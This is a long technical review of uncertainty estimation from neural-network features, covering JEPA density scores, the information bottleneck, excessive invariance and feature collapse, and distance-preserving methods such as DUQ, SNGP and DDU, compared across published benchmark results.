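The derivation makes the demanding assumptions that training reaches its optimum and that the features are Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari's results on LeJEPA's penalty give reason to doubt that this always holds. Useful encoders are also not one-to-one. If an encoder ignores lighting, many differently lit versions of a scene share one feature vector, and the derivation constrains only their combined total. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can then scale some of these inputs up and others down without affecting the result. The score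 could therefore be too high for a sunlit version of the scene and too low for one at dusk.

On synthetic data from Gaussian mixtures, where the true density is known, the correlation between the score and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More samples did not always raise the correlation. In 256 dimensions, it fell from 0.82 with 512 samples to 0.76 with 4,096.

The evidence on real images is mostly qualitative. Four pretrained encoders, including DINOv2 and MetaCLIP, tended to assign the highest and lowest probabilities in a class to the same kinds of picture. In bird classes, the most probable images showed birds in flight and the least probable showed them sitting. In a comparison of 5,000 images from each of several collections, handwritten digits and galaxies scored lower than ImageNet photographs, and the difference was clearer for encoders with larger training sets. The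 researchers reported no AUROCs, so the score is hard to compare with other detectors.

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives very high likelihoods to simple images, including the digits. If JEPA-SCORE were an exact density over pixels, it should also score these images highly. It doesn't, probably because the Jacobian reflects only the changes that the encoder responds to. This makes the score more useful for detection, but also means it is not quite the pixel density that the derivation describes.

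### Rare or new

The sitting birds also raise a doubt about what a low score means, since a sitting bird is hardly a new kind of thing. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) found that birds made up 60% and aeroplanes 24% of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest JEPA-SCORE under DINOv2. Many of the 25 were ostriches or stealth aircraft. CIFAR-10 has classes for both birds and aeroplanes, so these are unusual members of familiar categories.

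Park and Um also used the score to steer an image generator towards low densities. It produced, among other things, elderly women in military uniform and men with long hair. This suited their purpose, which was to generate underrepresented examples. When they added 30,000 such images to the training data of a classifier for facial attributes, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.746 to 0.775. The same behaviour would be a fault in a novelty alarm, which would go off for uncommon people as readily as for unknown objects.

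Hierarchical models have the same tendency. When Havtorn and colleagues reconstructed celebrity photographs from the upper layers alone, sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared, and a man with long hair became a woman. The upper layers had kept common features, so a score that depends on them can indicate a poor fit for a photograph of someone with uncommon features.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let $q(z)$ be the density of features from new kinds of object and $\pi$ the fraction of inputs that are new. The odds that an input is new are

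$$\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \cdot \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Suppose that 1% of inputs show new objects. Let $p(z)$ be the density of familiar objects in feature space and $q(z)$ the density of new ones, and take two images with the same low $p(z)$. If $q(z) = p(z)$ for the first image, the chance that it shows a new object is 1%. If $q(z)$ is a hundred times $p(z)$ for the second, the chance is about 50%. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases using $p(z)$ alone. Estimating $q$ requires either examples of new objects or an assumption about what they will look like.

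Likelihood also depends on the level of detail a model represents. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a model of breeds makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed. A detector based on that model would rate an ordinary dog as much more anomalous than an ordinary cat, even if its user only wanted to find other species. If the features recorded only species, dogs and cats would be equally probable and a fox could stand out, but the detector couldn't detect a new breed of dog.

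## What an encoder gains by ignoring nuisance variables

An encoder may record an animal's species and discard its breed. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) treats the choice of what to discard as an optimisation problem. The encoder should keep the input's information about a chosen target and as little else as possible. One of the paper's examples is the information that pictures of faces provide about people's names.

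Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target and $Z$ the features. The mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The encoder minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where one bit about the target is worth $\beta$ bits of description of the input. If $\beta$ is small, the best encoder gives every input the same features. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the features become sufficient, so that $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$. Among all sufficient features, the objective then favours those with the smallest $I(X;Z)$, which are called minimal.

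### Merging inputs without losing the label

Minimal sufficient features have a simple form, which Domb (2026) derives from classical results in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*. If the encoder represents $x$ by $z$, later steps have to work with $p(y \mid z)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the damage:

$$d(x,z) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

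It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and its average over all inputs is $I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y)$, the information about the target that the encoder has lost. Two inputs can therefore share the same features at no cost exactly when they have the same label probabilities. This makes the minimal sufficient features

$$z^*(x) = p(Y \mid X = x).$$

If an encoder's features are the label probabilities, they are sufficient for predicting the label. They are also minimal, because any other sufficient features determine those probabilities and so contain at least as much information.

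For a photograph that is equally likely to show a penguin, a seal or a beaver, $z^*$ is the list $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. The position of a single exact vector can therefore represent uncertainty. A trained encoder need not use this form, because any invertible relabelling of the features leaves both mutual informations unchanged. A later step may therefore need a nonlinear decoder to recover the probabilities.

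Domb's first example has six equally likely inputs and three labels:

| Inputs | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Before any merging, the label uncertainty is the same for every input:

$$-0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 2 \times 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.922 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose the encoder now gives inputs 1 and 2 the same features. The label probabilities of the merged group are the average of two identical lists, which is again $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, so the uncertainty is still 0.922 bits. The same is true of the other two pairs. If the encoder also merges the first two groups, their average is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$, which has an entropy of 1.369 bits. The average label uncertainty then rises:

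| What the encoder distinguishes | Information about the input | Average label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All six inputs | 2.585 bits | 0.922 bits |
| The three groups | 1.585 bits | 0.922 bits |
| The third group from the rest | 0.918 bits | 1.220 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |

The first merger saves exactly one bit, the one that recorded which member of each pair the input was, without losing any information about the label. Every later merger makes the label less certain than it is given the full input.

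### From minimal to invariant

Domb's form for the features implies that if a change to the input, such as a shift of the camera, leaves $p(Y \mid x)$ the same, then the best encoder gives the same features before and after. This invariance holds at every level of compression.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a bound that covers nuisance variables in general. Let $N$ be a variable that is independent of the target and affects the features only through the input. For sufficient features,

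$$I(Z;X) \;\geq\; I(Z;N,Y) \;=\; I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y \mid N) \;\geq\; I(Z;N) + I(X;Y).$$

The first step holds because the encoder sees $N$ and $Y$ only through $X$. The equality is the chain rule, and the last step uses the independence of $N$ and $Y$ together with sufficiency. Rearranging gives

$$I(Z;N) \leq I(Z;X) - I(X;Y).$$

Making the features smaller therefore removes nuisance information without anyone having to list the nuisances in advance or collect examples of them. If the input fully determines the label, the right side is zero for minimal features, so they contain no information about $N$.

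When some inputs are ambiguous, even minimal sufficient features can contain information about a nuisance variable. Suppose half of a collection's photographs show one species and half another, and half of each were taken in complete darkness, so the lighting is independent of the species. The minimal sufficient features take three values: certainly the first species, certainly the second, and fifty-fifty. They contain 1.5 bits about the input, of which 0.5 bits are about the species, so the bound allows up to one bit about the lighting. The features contain that full bit, because fifty-fifty occurs only in the dark, and any other sufficient features would contain it too. This is also the right behaviour for an uncertainty score, which should depend on the lighting only when darkness hides the animal.

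### What sufficient features do not record

A sufficient encoder must preserve $p(y \mid x)$ but need not preserve information about $p(x)$. In the example with six inputs, suppose input 2 appeared once for every million appearances of input 1. Their label probabilities would still be identical, so the minimal encoder would still merge them, and no score computed from the features could distinguish the rare input from the common one.

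For discrete inputs, the loss has an exact form. Since $x$ determines $z$,

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log p(x \mid z).$$

We can still estimate the first term, which measures how common such label probabilities are, from the features. The second term contains everything that distinguishes inputs with the same features. Discarding it removes the surface detail that made likelihood over pixels misleading, but also removes information about how typical the photograph was among photographs with the same label probabilities.

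An input from outside the training distribution can therefore receive ordinary features. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that minimal sufficient features for one target contain no information about an independent part of the input. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply the same reasoning to training sets from a single domain, such as X-rays. Because every training image is an X-ray, knowing this does not help to predict the disease, and ideal compression removes the information. They also suggest that a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it never needed colour to recognise one. This excessive invariance can occur even when the features are flawless for their original task.

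### Why reconstruction keeps the nuisance

The bottleneck objective explicitly penalizes information about the input. Most training objectives don't, so whether they remove nuisances depends on what the encoder is trained to predict. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), which adds a predicted distribution to the JEPA design, compares reconstruction with prediction in feature space.

Write the current input as $x = (s, n)$ and let $z'$ be the features of a future input. Huang assumes that $n$ says nothing about $z'$ once $s$ is known. A reconstruction model maximises

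$$\log p(x \mid z) = \log p(s \mid z) + \log p(n \mid s, z).$$

Features that omit $n$ do worse on the second term, so the best reconstruction requires both parts. Most of the possible improvement can come from encoding $n$. For a dog in long grass, the object took 3 bits and everything else took 8,000, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the grass.

A model that predicts future features instead maximises $\log p(z' \mid z)$. By assumption,

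$$p(z' \mid s, n) = p(z' \mid s),$$

so features that contain $s$ alone reach exactly the same optimum as features that contain both. The proof establishes a tie. Prediction in feature space permits the encoder to drop the nuisance but gives it no reason to, and any pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere, for example from a small number of feature dimensions. The assumption also matters. If the target features $z'$ themselves contain a nuisance that persists over time, encoding it helps the prediction.

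Huang's experiment tests this harder case. Each observation has 20 dimensions and mixes a four-dimensional signal, which rotates steadily, with a four-dimensional distractor. The distractor drifts slowly, so it is partly predictable. The models are linear and have only four feature dimensions, so they cannot keep both in full. The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) that a linear readout recovers on test data when the distractor is strongest.

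| Model | What it predicts | Signal | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Current observation | 0.499 | 0.620 |
| Autoregressive model | Next observation | 0.578 | 0.449 |
| JEPA | Next features | 0.930 | 0.183 |
| VJEPA | Distribution of next features | 0.870 | 0.251 |

The proof cannot explain this result, because the distractor helps to predict its own future. Huang's comparison with classical statistics is more useful. Reconstruction behaves like principal component analysis, which favours the directions with the most variance, whereas a JEPA behaves like canonical correlation analysis, which favours the directions in which past and future are most strongly correlated. In this experiment the signal is more predictable than the distractor, because each distractor value explains only 81% of the variance of the next. A loud but perfectly regular distractor, such as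 a ticking clock, might well remain in a JEPA's features.

### When a code represents uncertainty

If $z^*$ is the list of label probabilities, a network doesn't necessarily represent uncertainty just because a decoder can recover those probabilities from its features. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) show why in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. The raw input is also sufficient, so a strong enough decoder can compute the probabilities from an exact copy of it.

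Kalburge and Lengyel re-examine an earlier experiment in which a network learned to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy cues. Researchers then froze its hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which seemed to prove that the hidden layer represented how reliable the first two were. But the larger network performs equally well with a "copycat" layer that only passes its inputs along. Kalburge and Lengyel call the mistaken inference the readout fallacy.

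Their alternative, the functional information bottleneck, requires that the posterior over the hidden quantity be decodable from the features and that the input itself not be. The second requirement is a proxy for invariance to all nuisance variables at once. Mutual information is hard to estimate in neural networks, so they instead train one probe to predict the posterior, which should succeed, and another to reconstruct the input, which should fail. A code that meets both requirements is strongly probabilistic. A weakly probabilistic code may keep other details of the input, as long as a linear readout can isolate the posterior. This weaker version suits an encoder whose later tasks are unknown.

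The tests used small problems whose posteriors could be computed exactly. In two of them, the inputs were the spike counts of two groups of 50 simulated neurons, whose overall activity level varied from trial to trial. The networks estimated the hidden quantity well and the posterior could be decoded from them, but the input could be recovered from them about as well as from the copycat. When tested on activity levels outside the training range, networks that combined cues estimated the posterior's mean well, but their estimate of its width stayed fixed and so no longer reflected how certain the answer was.

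Recurrent networks that tracked a moving quantity did no better. They compressed their inputs somewhat, but their posteriors were harder to decode than the copycat's, and cutting the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did not help. Weakly probabilistic codes did not appear consistently either. So accurate answers are poor evidence that a network has computed a posterior, at least when it is trained with a plain squared error loss, as these networks were.

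### What trained encoders discard

It is hard to measure what an ordinary encoder has discarded, because an encoder that assigns real-valued vectors to discrete inputs almost never maps two of them to exactly the same point. The features therefore still determine the input, and $H(X \mid Z) = 0$. But the information may be useless if it sits in the tenth decimal place, so researchers add noise to the features or measure how much a decoder recovers.

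If a linear probe fails to recover information from an encoder's features, that is weak evidence that the information is gone, because a better decoder might recover it. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared encoders of small binary image patches, using encoders whose noisy features differed in information by a known amount. When one encoder was task-trained and the other random, a linear decoder correctly ranked the two by information in 67.8% of cases, and the best possible decoder did so in 90.1%.

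Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, asked whether a contrastive loss removes nuisances by itself. They trained one encoder on images and another on a list of the factors behind each image, such as shape, size and colour, using the contrastive loss InfoNCE to align the two sets of features. In each run they left one factor off the list, which made it a nuisance because only the image contained it. Features restricted to the information shared by the image and the list would have lost that factor.

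They then trained a linear classifier to predict the missing factor $N$ from the image features, and computed the uncertainty reduction ratio

$$\frac{\hat I(Z;N)}{H(N)},$$

where $\hat I$ is a lower bound on the mutual information. A ratio of 0% means that the classifier found nothing, and 100% that the features determine the factor. The three collections show flat white shapes (DSprites), objects moved by a robot arm (MPI3D) and coloured solids in a simple room (Shapes3D). Each cell gives the ratio for a convolutional encoder, followed by the ratio for a small vision transformer.

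| Missing factor | DSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 16.1%, 2.8% | 12.4%, 2.8% | 8.5%, 1.1% |
| Shape | 77.1%, 64.9% | 10.3%, 7.0% | 8.7%, 8.7% |
| Size | 66.3%, 30.7% | 37.8%, 20.8% | 7.2%, 6.9% |
| Object colour | not varied | 68.8%, 63.5% | 54.1%, 53.5% |

The encoders kept some information about every nuisance variable, and the true amounts could be larger because the ratios are lower bounds. Architecture, as well as the loss, affected which information remained. Both architectures kept most of the colour information, but the transformer lost nearly all of the location information. Deeper encoders and higher temperatures in InfoNCE also removed more nuisance information.

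InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on the information that the two sets of features share, but does not directly limit what else they contain. Almudévar and colleagues do cite a proof that perfectly matched features minimise the loss when the number of negative examples is unlimited. Perfectly matched image features could not contain a factor that the other encoder never saw, so the traces of such factors suggest that ordinary training falls well short of this ideal.

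The proposed remedy adds the squared distance between matching features to the loss, with a weight $\beta$. At a fixed temperature, a larger $\beta$ removed more of the nuisance but also some of the shared information. When the temperature was trainable, it fell as $\beta$ rose, and at the highest values of $\beta$ the nuisance returned to roughly its original level. In an image-captioning system, a weight of 0.1 raised a standard caption score from 91.7 to 93.0, but the system found the right caption for an image less often (63.0% of the time, down from 64.2%). At 0.3, both figures were lower than without the penalty.

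Large encoders trained on everyday photographs also retain information about nuisance variables. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) masked the central 95% of each photograph, which removes most of the subject, and trained linear classifiers on the frozen features. The classifiers still predicted camera settings well above chance. When the photographs were unmasked, their similarity in feature space also reflected whether a smartphone had taken them, most strongly for encoders trained contrastively on images and captions. Captions rarely mention the camera, so this result agrees with the missing-factor experiment.

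Probes test one named factor at a time. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, instead estimate everything that the features leave open. Many images can have nearly the same features, and their feature uncertainty network predicts the centre and spread of that set. It works on a compressed version $v$ of the image, and first learns the average

$$\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[v \mid z]$$

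by minimising squared error. A second network then predicts the covariance of the remaining error $r = v - \mu(z)$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top \Sigma(z)^{-1} r + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \Sigma(z).$$

The first term penalises a spread that is too small for the actual errors, and the second penalises one that is larger than necessary. The covariance links neighbouring positions because a detail such as the exact path of an edge affects several of them at once. The standard deviations, arranged by position, form a map of what the features leave uncertain. An image generator turns samples from this distribution into pictures.

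The researchers trained the system on 68,410 ImageNet photographs for each of five encoders, which had learned from class labels, from images alone or from captions. CLIP, a separate image-recognition model, assigned 79.3% to 81.4% of the recovered pictures to the same class as the originals. The encoders had therefore kept most of the recognisable content. However, the generator invents plausible detail, so a sharp blade of grass in a recovered picture may not match one in the original. The features were also grids with one vector for each image region, and such grids usually retain more information than a single vector for the whole image.

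The evidence for the map is weaker than the evidence for the pictures. Any error in the predicted average inflates the spread, so a large value may come from a poor inversion network rather than a discarded detail. Predicting a separate spread for each value worked no better than using one fixed spread everywhere when the model left out the links between positions, with perceptual errors of 0.176 and 0.175. Including the links lowered the error to 0.171.

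Even a perfect map of this kind would describe uncertainty about the image, $H(X \mid Z)$, rather than about the label, $H(Y \mid Z)$. If an encoder discards all detail about the grass in a photo of a dog on a lawn, the lawn's appearance remains very uncertain given $Z$, but $Z$ may still leave no doubt that the animal is a dog.

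## What an encoder loses by ignoring too much

Ordinary training can lead an encoder to discard parts of the dog as well as details of the lawn. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of a picture can change without affecting a classifier's output at all. They call $x^*$ an invariance-based adversarial example of $x$ if

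$$f(x^*) = f(x) \quad \text{but} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x),$$

where $o$ is an oracle, such as a person, who gives the correct label, and $f$ is either the features at some layer or the final output. The better-known kind of adversarial example is the reverse, a small change that leaves the meaning alone but changes the classifier's answer. That failure comes from too much sensitivity to the nuisance variable, and this one from too little sensitivity to the semantic variable.

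### Different pictures, identical outputs

It is hard to find two inputs with exactly the same output in an ordinary network, because the network can't run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible classifier, whose output has as many entries as the image has values. The first entries, $z_s$, are the class scores. The rest, $z_n$, play no part in the classification. Their attack takes $z_s$ from one image and $\tilde z_n$ from another, then inverts the network:

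$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

With both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, $x^*$ looked like the second image, including its object, even though all its class probabilities were exactly those of the first. The class scores therefore did not capture what people recognise in an image. The classifier was about as accurate as the standard ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. For the non-invertible ResNet-152, a gradient-based search also found pairs of images that looked different but produced approximately equal outputs.

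Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the usual classification loss. An invertible network keeps all the information about the label $y$, which divides into two parts:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

Training increases only the label information in $z_s$, the part of the representation that the classifier uses. Once a few cues are enough to predict the training labels, training doesn't require the other cues to be in $z_s$, so they can remain in $z_n$, which the classifier ignores. With digits, a second classifier trained on $z_n$ alone was more accurate than the original.

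Their alternative objective trains this second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ and trains the network to make it fail, which forces cues about the label into $z_s$. After training, swapping $z_n$ between two digits changed the handwriting style but not the digit.

They also tested the objective on digits with an extra clue during training, a single pixel whose position revealed the class. The test digits lacked this pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% of them after ordinary training and 34.7% after training with the new objective. When the clue was a background texture, and textures were paired with digits at random in the test images, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The objective helped, but the network still relied heavily on the clues.

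### When robustness goes too far

A follow-up by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, explains why training against the better-known kind of adversarial example can make the problem worse. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly robust to small changes, but it also misses every change of meaning. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Small changes rarely affect the rounded image, but two images that people read as a one and a four can become identical after rounding.

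In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on MNIST digits, the only image dataset at the time on which researchers could train classifiers to withstand fairly large changes. An algorithm altered each digit to resemble a similar digit of another class, and 40 people labelled the results. Most of them agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits when the algorithm could change only a limited number of pixels (about 26 on average), and for 37 of 100 when it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

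The researchers then checked how often classifiers' labels matched people's on the digits whose label had changed. When only a few pixels were changed, an ordinary classifier matched people on 80% of these digits, and the five robust ones matched on 27% to 58%. With small changes to every pixel, the figures were 51% and 8% to 27%. One further model had a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at or above 87% under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 50 digits that a researcher edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the level of chance. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as right even when the edit has turned the digit into a different one.

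Adding rotated and shifted digits to the robust training improved agreement with people, though an ordinary classifier still did better. These results concern a classifier's final decisions. Tramèr and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the opposite for internal representations: in robust models, it was hard to find images with different meanings but nearly identical representations. Robust training could therefore make a classifier's answers too invariant but its features more informative, which would help an uncertainty score computed from those features.

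### An airplane among cats and dogs

An encoder can lose important information without an adversary. Suppose that each photograph reduces to two measurements, $m$ for the length of a muzzle or nose and $w$ for the presence of wings. A simple encoder combines them into one feature:

$$z = a\,m + b\,w.$$

1. All the training pictures show cats or dogs, so $w = 0$ in every one. Training adjusts $a$ until long and short muzzles are far apart.
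2. The gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ is $\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\, w$, which is also zero for every picture. The training data therefore give no reason to change $b$. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it towards zero.
3. The encoder then receives a picture of an airplane with $m = 1$ and $w = 1$. If $b = 0$, its feature is $z = a$, exactly the same as for a dog with $m = 1$.
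4. Any uncertainty score is a function of $z$, so $u(f(x_{\text{plane}})) = u(f(x_{\text{dog}}))$.

No class probability, density or distance computed from the features can recover the wings, or any other detail the encoder has discarded. In a real network, $b$ starts at a random value and may not reach zero, so the airplane's features might end up close to a dog's instead of identical.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named this effect feature collapse. They also explain why training data alone can't settle whether it is a fault. In their example, an input has two measurements, each usually within a few units of zero, and only the sign of the first matters for the label. A new input then arrives with the values 1 and 1,000. If the second measurement is a medical one, the model should raise an alarm.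 If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so the user has to decide which measurements matter.

### Forcing features to preserve distances

The main remedy requires distances between features to reflect distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\leq\; d(f(x), f(x')) \;\leq\; L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad L_1 > 0.$$

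Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the lower bound prevents collapse, because different inputs can't share the same features. The upper bound helps the model generalise by keeping the features smooth, so that small changes to the input have limited effects.

The lower bound also rules out exact invariance. If $x \neq x'$, then $d(f(x), f(x')) \geq L_1\, d(x, x') > 0$, so $f(x) \neq f(x')$. The encoder must therefore preserve differences in lighting, camera angle and background as well as differences in wings. The minimal features of the information bottleneck are the same for any two inputs with the same label probabilities, so an encoder that satisfies the bound cannot produce them when two different inputs share those probabilities.

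A typical encoder can't satisfy the bound for all possible images. ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph into 512 features, and no continuous function can map so many dimensions into so few without giving some different inputs the same output. The bound could still hold on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, but researchers use training methods that encourage it without guaranteeing it.

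**DUQ**, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a central point $e_c$ in feature space for each class, and scores how well an input fits the class by

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of $e_c$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the prediction is uncertain if even that score is low. Unlike ordinary class probabilities, these scores don't have to sum to one, so the airplane could score low for both cats and dogs.

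To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \left[\, \Big\| \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\|^2 - 1 \right]^2.$$

The penalty grows if the summed scores respond too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. In a two-dimensional test, penalising only strong responses left the model confident far from its training data. But the penalty constrains the response in only one direction at each point, and the researchers acknowledge that collapse remains mathematically possible in the others.

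**SNGP**, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process as the output layer, whose predictions become less certain far from the training data. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which limits how much the layer can stretch its input. It works together with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

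$$(1 - c)\,\|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\leq\; (1 + c)\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the factors are $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ and $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so two inputs could end up a thousand times closer. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, add that controlling each layer separately is imprecise. In their test, a spectrally normalised network learned $y = 50x$ only once its upper limit reached about 100, although a limit of 50 should be enough. Their own design sets both bounds for the whole function with two parameters, which strengthens the guarantee but also prevents the encoder from being invariant to anything.

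*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduces a simpler method, DDU. It trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the classifier's features. A low total density $q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y)$ indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the entropy of the class probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty. DUQ can't separate the two this way, because an ambiguous image halfway between two class centres can be as far from both as an unfamiliar one.

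These methods are still in use. In November 2026, the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* presented DUQ and DDU as its two feature-space methods, and the software library *probly* (2026) implements both.

### Which distance?

The choice of distance $d$ matters. Spectral normalisation uses the Euclidean distance between the raw values of two inputs, which for images means pixel distance. In a photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to every value brightens the image and moves it by $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. Redrawing a dog's muzzle as a cat's might change 25 pixels, or 75 values, by 0.5 each, which moves the image by only $0.5 \times \sqrt{75} \approx 4.3$.

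The lower bound then forces the features to move by at least $5.5\,L_1$ for the brighter photograph, even though it shows the same dog. The upper bound lets them move by at most $4.3\,L_2$ for the new muzzle. The remedy thus brings back into the features the surface similarity that made likelihood over pixels misleading. In a real example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by a distance of 19, no more than barely visible random noise does.

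In principle, a better distance would resolve the conflict. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, state the upper and lower bounds with a distance $d$ that is positive only if two inputs differ in meaning. For two photographs of the same dog in different light, $d(x, x') = 0$, so the upper bound forces their features to be equal. The lower bound separates only inputs that differ in meaning. A user would want both properties, but spectral normalisation doesn't enforce them.

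Such a distance is also hard to obtain. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task. With that distance, you could label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. A partial solution is to build known invariances into the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use convolutional layers to make DUQ invariant to shifts of the image. A strict lower bound based on pixel distance would rule out even this invariance, because it would force the network to separate an image from its shifted copy.

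### Detecting new objects and detecting mistakes

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, DUQ's gradient penalty raised the detection AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Much of that gain made up for a weakness of DUQ without the penalty, since an ordinary classifier's uncertainty already reached 0.906. DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

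Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting each set of unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 95.98% | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 94.60% | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 96.04% | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 95.97% | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Average of five networks | 96.59% | 0.977 | 0.921 |

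DDU nearly matched five networks while using the compute of one. It did much worse when the familiar data were ImageNet photographs and the unfamiliar data came from ImageNet-O. It scored 0.594 with ResNet-50, while class-probability entropy scored 0.507, which is close to guessing.

DDU's separation of ambiguous from unfamiliar inputs also helped in an experiment where the model selected which digits people should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The model reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits when it selected them by density. Its accuracy never exceeded about 50% when it used the entropy of the class probabilities instead, probably because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, which teach it little.

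Detecting unfamiliar images is different from detecting wrong predictions. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested the second ability in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, using images with increasing noise, blur and other corruption, and simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain. Most of these methods don't output probabilities, so they measured whether uncertainty was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, which is a weaker requirement than strict calibration. The table gives the AUROC.

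| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train | did not train |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Average of several networks | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

DDU's density predicted mistakes less well than the simple entropy in every column, and worse than guessing for the driving scenes. SNGP did better, and it is the only one of the three whose uncertainty comes from its predicted class probabilities. The DDU paper recommends class-probability entropy for ambiguous familiar images, but this test used only the density.

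The two sets of results are compatible. Mukhoti and colleagues count it as a success when the density flags corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and DDU did this well. But a classifier often still recognises a slightly blurred dog, so a density that falls whenever an image is blurred detects the blur but gives little indication of which predictions are wrong. Postels and colleagues suggest that extra information in the features makes them a poor guide to correctness.

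They also found that a stronger distance constraint did not reliably give a better score. In a test with rotated digits, stronger penalties in DUQ were associated with worse rankings of mistakes (a correlation of −0.83). They suspect the cause is the underlying Euclidean distance, which is not very meaningful for images.

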